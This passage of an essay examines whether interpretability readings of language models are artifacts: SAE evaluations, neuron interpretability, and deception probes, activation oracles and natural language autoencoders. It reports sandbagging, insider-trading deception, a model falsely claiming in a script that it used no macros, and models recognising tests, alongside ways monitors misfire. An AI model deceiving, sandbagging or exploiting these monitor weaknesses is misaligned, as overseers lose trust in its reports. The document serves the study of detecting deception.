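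The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. If a direction of length one has an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point, it can still have a learned part, at right angles to that start, of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can overlap with a real feature about thirty times as much as a random direction typically would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits.

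| Required overlap with the random start | Largest possible learned part | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues take the stable scores as a sign that these tests cannot show that features are meaningful. The numbers fit at least as well with the idea that even a small learned part allows good edits. Without any learned part, the score falls most of the way to 0.5.

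Interpretability scores need similar care because they depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In both versions with random directions, the encoder was trained on real activations. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. Frozen directions scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE, and even the frozen encoder did clearly better than chance. Among tens of thousands of features, one will probably correlate with sentiment, which is the look-elsewhere effect again. So finding a feature that tracks a concept is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated it.

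Fully trained SAEs were still better overall. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison in two further layers, one of them in Llama, with three training runs per version. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. TopK, which did best on artificial data, had no special advantage on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports little more than that, since even a high score on these tests leaves open whether a dictionary contains the model's concepts.

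### An artifact of the sparsity penalty

Crosscoders are a clear case of an SAE-like method imposing its own pattern. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that compares two models, usually a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each feature has one level of activity for both models, but a separate direction in each. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost zero length, the concept appears to be new in the chat model.

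With the standard sparsity penalty, the features fell neatly into three groups: base-only, shared and chat-only. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the penalty produced this division. The shrinkage described above can make a concept that both models share look unique to one of them. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, and λ is 0.4. The penalty reduces each strength by λ/2 = 0.2, which leaves 0.8 in the chat model and nothing in the base model.

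The researchers developed a check called Latent Scaling, which measures how large a copy of a supposedly chat-only feature would best fit the base model's activations. In the example, the best fit is 0.15 of the original strength, so the feature is not unique to the chat model. When the researchers applied the check to real crosscoders, they found such false chat-only features.

The researchers then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which does not shrink the features. To test the fix, they measured how much the supposedly chat-only features narrowed the gap between the base model's predictions and the chat model's. A feature that captures something new in the chat model should help close that gap. The length of the directions correctly identified the features that helped in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the older version, where the researchers needed Latent Scaling to find them.

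BatchTopK found more features that were truly specific to one model than the old penalty did. These included features for refusing requests, detecting false information and answering questions about the assistant's persona. The results are among the best evidence for SAE-like methods, because the features had to affect the model's predictions, which a good description alone would not guarantee. BatchTopK was also one of the designs that failed to recover the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Both results can be true because a feature can affect a model's predictions without exactly matching any of the model's own concepts.

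SAEs can find real structure in some cases. An earlier study of models trained on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Chess is in one respect a harder test than language, because a rare word automatically gives an SAE a sparse pattern, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to a single symbol. Heap and colleagues also found that SAEs could recover known features almost perfectly in a small artificial example, as long as λ was neither too large nor too small and the dictionary was large enough. But a researcher who has only the dictionary and its scores cannot tell which features are real.

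### Were the neurons mixed in the first place?

Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought, which would make SAEs less necessary. The studies argue that earlier researchers measured the wrong numbers, used weak tools or looked only at what activates a neuron.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a problem with the choice of numbers. Inside an MLP layer, each neuron has an activation *h*, which the layer multiplies by that neuron's own output vector *w*. The layer's output is the sum

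h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

Earlier comparisons with SAEs treated each number in this output as a neuron. But if a single neuron is active and its vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), all four output numbers change, so a researcher who looks at the outputs will count four active neurons instead of one.

Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". They kept the most important parts of the model, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the preference for the right verb remained. Circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of outputs. With a better method of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, which made the neuron circuits as compact as those built from SAE features.

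The same distinction applies to Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparison of BERT's neurons with random directions. They used the output of BERT's final layer, where there is less reason to expect each number to have its own meaning. Their comparison therefore does not show that the activations inside MLP layers are equally hard to interpret, although their warning about the choice of texts still holds.

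A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, therefore examines what neurons contribute to the output, as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of a Gospel, John. In both of these otherwise unrelated cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", a link that an automated description of when the neuron activates omits. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

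Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic evidence for superposition. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and 99 to 100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of space, at least in this family of models.

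He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Some neurons appeared to mix unrelated jobs because of the tools used to study them. One neuron for the Titanic gave this impression because the software looked only at the preceding words, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

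Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the connection clear, but a researcher who is free to look for connections can find one between many pairs of things. The 90% estimate would mean much more if random directions scored far lower under the same rules.

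In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons more strictly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because one that merely summarised a few examples would be unlikely to predict what else would activate the neuron. They also report that some neurons really are mixed.

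Their other main result is that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, nobody can follow that many at once. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they were explaining one choice between two verbs.

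The post also suggests that the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mainly numbers to one block, every neuron in that block will seem to specialise in numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The check has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

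In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up interpretability research partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A description of a neuron or an SAE feature that works on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so unlike SAEs, they require no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error.

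The original reason for using SAEs may still apply in parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition in MLP neurons would create too much interference, but still expects something like it in the residual stream. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layers have neurons and must carry information from all of them, so it needs much more compression. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both trained their SAEs on language models' residual streams. If Linsefors is right, researchers can read the MLP layers neuron by neuron, but they will still need an SAE or some other method to separate the features in the residual stream.

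## Could a reading of an AI model's motives be an artifact?

When an AI model gives a false answer, it may be mistaken, playing a role, following an instruction or trying to deceive. The answer often fits several explanations, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations. Some train a deception probe, which gives each response a score. Others use a second language model to describe the activations in words. Either tool can pick up real information and still give a wrong account of the model's motives, much as the BICEP2 team measured a real signal but misjudged its source.

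### A probe for deception

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) is a leading study of such probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill's team trained one of its probes. The team told a language model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same reply in both cases, such as a sentence beginning "The blue whale is the". The probe had to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. The team left out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe could not simply learn whether the finished statement was true.

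They tested the probe on quite different material. In one setting, the model acts as a trading bot, receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and later has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 in such settings, which means that if you pair a random deceptive response with a random honest one, the probe scores the deceptive one higher in more than 96% of pairs. Guessing would achieve 50%. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

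A probe with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms, because most responses are presumably honest. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at which the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999.

### What else a probe can detect

The training labels record which instruction the model received, not what it intended. Suppose the activations contain a number *d*, which is 1 when the model intends to deceive, and a number *r*, which is 1 when it plays a dishonest character. If the two always occur together in the training data, probes that calculate *d*, *r* or (*d* + *r*)/2 all separate the examples perfectly. But when the model writes a story about a swindler, *d* is 0 and *r* is 1, so the three probes give 0, 1 and 0.5. More training data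 of the same kind would not show which of the three probes the researchers have. According to Natarajan and colleagues, such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to find out what their performance depends on. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. A probe trained with the original wording averaged 0.689 across ten collections of honest and deceptive responses. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had been told to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, it scored 0.374, so it usually rated the honest response as more deceptive.

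Matching the instructions to the type of deception seemed to help. When the researchers picked the best of these more specific probes for each collection, the average score rose to 0.797. But they made those picks after seeing the scores, so the look-elsewhere effect probably accounts for some of the gain. A single probe chosen on separate data averaged 0.721.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes. They had language models answer factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could separate the two kinds of answer by detecting the instruction to play a character, so the researchers also placed both kinds after the same instruction.

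In another test, the researchers gave the model a question such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, (13), disobeyed that instruction, while the wrong one, [11], followed it. The table shows how often some of the probes rated the correct answer as more truthful than the wrong one in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character's instruction | True answer breaks the format |
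|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including cases where obeying means answering wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows results for the researchers' own probe. As they acknowledge, its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because its training data already separated truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 with the same character's instruction is better evidence that this training helped.

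These tests concern false statements rather than deceptive intent. A model playing a flat-earther may not intend to deceive anyone, so a good probe for intent could reasonably ignore its statements. But brackets should not make the probe rate a wrong sum as more honest. There are probably other confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests that set truth against a suspected confounder, yet it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instruction.

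Better probes may be possible with the same kind of training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes probes trained on role-play and tested on insider trading and sandbagging. A probe trained using only 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations did nearly as well as one trained on the target cases. But the researchers needed labelled examples of the target cases to find these components, and simpler ways of ranking them failed.

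### Why labelled deception is scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelled examples of real deception are hard to obtain. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a response as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

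A misleading response may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators, but it probably does so by instinct. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to react to the name. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if he expected his opponent to react differently. To tell whether a model's response is a reflex or a strategy, researchers need to change what the model is likely to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

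A model may also be acting. In one MASK scenario, it plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing a novel, beginning "I snap to attention". The reply would count as dishonest under MASK's rules because it contradicts a fact in the instructions, but writing dialogue for a character who lies isn't lying. The insider trading setting has the same problem, because the model is told to play a trading bot called Alpha. We therefore can't tell from Goldowsky-Dill's high score in that setting whether the probe detected an intent to deceive or a performance of one.

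Instructions can change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini may have updated its belief, in which case its false answer was an honest mistake. But when Gemini was given MASK's instructions instead, telling it that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

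Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an explicit plan to deceive in that reasoning is good evidence for labelling the answer deceptive. But if researchers label only such cases as deceptive, a probe may learn to detect words about deception. They would also have no examples to test whether it detects deception that the model doesn't write about. Labelling statements that a model knows to be false is easier, though researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

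### Tools that describe activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. A researcher inserts activations into its prompt and asks, for example, whether the model is hiding something. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the original oracles were trained on roughly a million examples, about 600,000 of which involved identifying words just before or after the point where the researchers had recorded the activations.

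*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations without being given a question. An NLA consists of two models. One turns a list of activations into a description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. As with an SAE, training reduces the reconstruction error, so it favours descriptions that help the second model, whether or not they are true. The finished NLAs reproduced 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

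When the researchers started from untrained copies, the descriptions were nonsense, so they first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to describe what a language model reading a text must be "thinking about". They admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through later training. A description that sounds like a train of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model had one, because the descriptions were patterned on imagined thoughts.

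NLA output also contains many false claims about the text the model is reading, and longer training did not make them less frequent. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These findings came from claims that the researchers could check against the text, so they may not hold for claims about motives.

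### Do the descriptions come from the activations?

A model that describes another model's activations can give a correct answer without learning anything about how that model works. It may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and draw its own conclusions (researchers call this text inversion), or it may already know the answer. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate such tools. On Llama 3.1 8B, a trained describing tool averaged 64%, as did the same language model given only the text and the question. On Ministral, the tool averaged 61%, and the language model given only the text and the question averaged 68%.

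This means the questions could not show whether the tools used the activations. Li and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which the describing model had knowledge that the other model lacked. The describing model often made up answers from that knowledge.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test that kept the text the same. The researchers gave Qwen3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They selected 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and recorded the activations at each phrase for both kinds of problem. An oracle that could detect whether the model had the necessary fact should have given different answers for the two. The oracle gave the same classification for both in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

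They had asked the oracle about topics censored in China, to see whether it could extract facts that Qwen left out of its answers. They also removed the activations as a null test, and the oracle sometimes revealed more than it had with them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently made it more likely to state them.

Other tests show that descriptions can depend on the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes four models, each fine-tuned in three versions to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". Descriptions from NLAs trained on the original models still named the right word at 14 to 27% of positions. Text inversion cannot explain this, because the text was the same for all three versions of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues recovered most such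 words in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) by describing the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. But narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, so a hidden word may be much easier to read than a motive that arose in ordinary training.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools explain ordinary behaviour. They collected unexpected responses and changed the prompts to see what caused each one. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another AI model to predict which changes to a prompt would matter, with or without help from a tool. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles,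 NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for the changes that did matter, only 0.6% of descriptions stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. This is a serious limitation, because a motive is a kind of cause. A description that mentions deception near a false answer does not show that an intent to deceive produced the answer.

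Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to testing a motive. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge had to tell from an NLA description whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after 100 of 500 training steps, and changes that helped on most other tests made no difference. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

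Bazzani and Mossing got better results for other kinds of information. Qwen3-8B, for instance, was usually more accurate at identifying a writer's native language from the NLA's descriptions than from the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model represented but could not report when asked directly. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training, but they could do this only for claims that a judge could check against the text, which excludes most claims about motives.

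Newer activation oracles have similar limits. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, made them more convenient to use but call the gains in capability marginal. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that the answers come with no measure of confidence. The best remedy they found was to have the oracle score a list of possible answers. This suits a search for a hidden word, but an auditor who wants to know a model's motive may not have a complete list. An oracle's failure to name a concept can also be misleading. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that confidently missed a concept the original oracle could still recover.

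### Internal readings in system cards

Developers already use readings of a model's internals in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss an example from the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and stated in its script that it had not. The NLA described this statement as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's own output mentioned no such aim.

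To check whether NLAs can read such reasoning, the researchers studied another model, Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, turned the descriptions back into activations, and added the resulting change to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change to the activations. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the answer. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public interface. The experiment also used a different model and task, so it supports the method more than the reading of Mythos Preview's motive.

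The researchers checked another reading from the audit of Opus 4.6 more directly. They gave the model a sum to solve with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method, which estimates how SAE features affect the output, indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied more on its own result. An auditor who saw only the word "deception" could have concluded that the model had planned it.

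Their most systematic checks concerned whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as positive if any of the 50 mentioned a test. Even if each description had only an independent 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 39% of ordinary responses (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as positive. In a null test on 50 ordinary coding conversations, only two did, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, although in seven of those 10 the model never expressed any suspicion. Rates just above 5% are weak evidence, however, because two positives in the 50 ordinary conversations are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%.

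The readings also tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but a tool that merely recognised test-like text would behave the same way. As a better check, the researchers changed the activations directly. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the readings in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them, so the readings depended on the activations. However, the researchers had derived the direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the NLA may only have detected that statement.

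### Counterparts of the historical errors

The table compares the historical errors with the problems described above.

| Historical error | Closest AI counterpart | Check that would expose it | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesosome: a fixative created the structure | Instructions or narrow fine-tuning create the pattern that a tool detects | Test the tool on deception that nobody requested or trained | Only partly, because it is unclear which examples count |
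| BICEP2: dust passed for gravitational waves | A probe responds to role-play or disobedience | Use examples in which truth and the suspected cause point in opposite directions | Yes, for three suspected causes; all eight older probes failed at least one test |
| OPERA: a faulty connection shifted the result | A fault in an oracle hides a concept that the activations contain | Read the same activations with another tool | Yes, for some fine-tuned oracles |
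| Einstein from noise: the template supplied the face | The describing model supplies the answer | Remove the activations, or change them but keep the text | Yes; oracles did poorly, but NLAs could name hidden words |
| Dead salmon: many tests produced false positives | Researchers try many probes or tokens and report the strongest result | Choose on one set of data and measure on another, or count alarms on ordinary conversations | Yes, on a small scale |

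The hardest artifact to check for is one that the preparation itself creates, as happened with the mesosome. Microbiologists could test whether the fixative was responsible by freezing the cells instead. AI researchers can similarly leave out the instruction to deceive, but the model may then not deceive, or they may have no way to know if it does.

### Limits of the comparison

AI researchers have some advantages over the microbiologists and physicists. They can run the same model on the same text with and without an instruction, whereas Nanninga could not examine the same bacterium with and without osmium. They can change a single word and repeat the experiment as often as they like. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about one or two dollars each. When a model is public, outsiders can repeat such experiments, though only Anthropic can record the activations of its Claude models.

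AI researchers can record a model's activations exactly and still misinterpret them, just as people misinterpreted the chemist's accurate thermometer readings and BICEP2's accurate map. They can test an interpretation by changing the activations and observing the behaviour, but the results may be ambiguous. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success in detecting deception does not always mean success in controlling it, so a direction that works well in a probe may not change what the model does.

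OPERA's team also had a reason to keep looking for faults, because its result contradicted relativity. AI researchers have no settled theory of when a language model can intend to deceive, or of how strong the evidence in its activations should be. A false reading may therefore look plausible, especially to people who already expect deception. The mesosome is the closest precedent in this respect, since no established theory ruled it out.

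Agreement between tools may be weak evidence if the tools share assumptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's descriptions. But both tools start from the same model's activations, and researchers often use language models to label the features, write the descriptions and judge whether the two agree. A bias those models share could affect every step, just as one fixative affected both thin sections and freeze-fractures.

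A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications. If a model treats a test as fiction, a probe's error rate on that test may not apply to ordinary use. Researchers can measure a probe's false alarms on ordinary conversations, but to measure how much deception it misses in them, they would need to know which conversations were deceptive.
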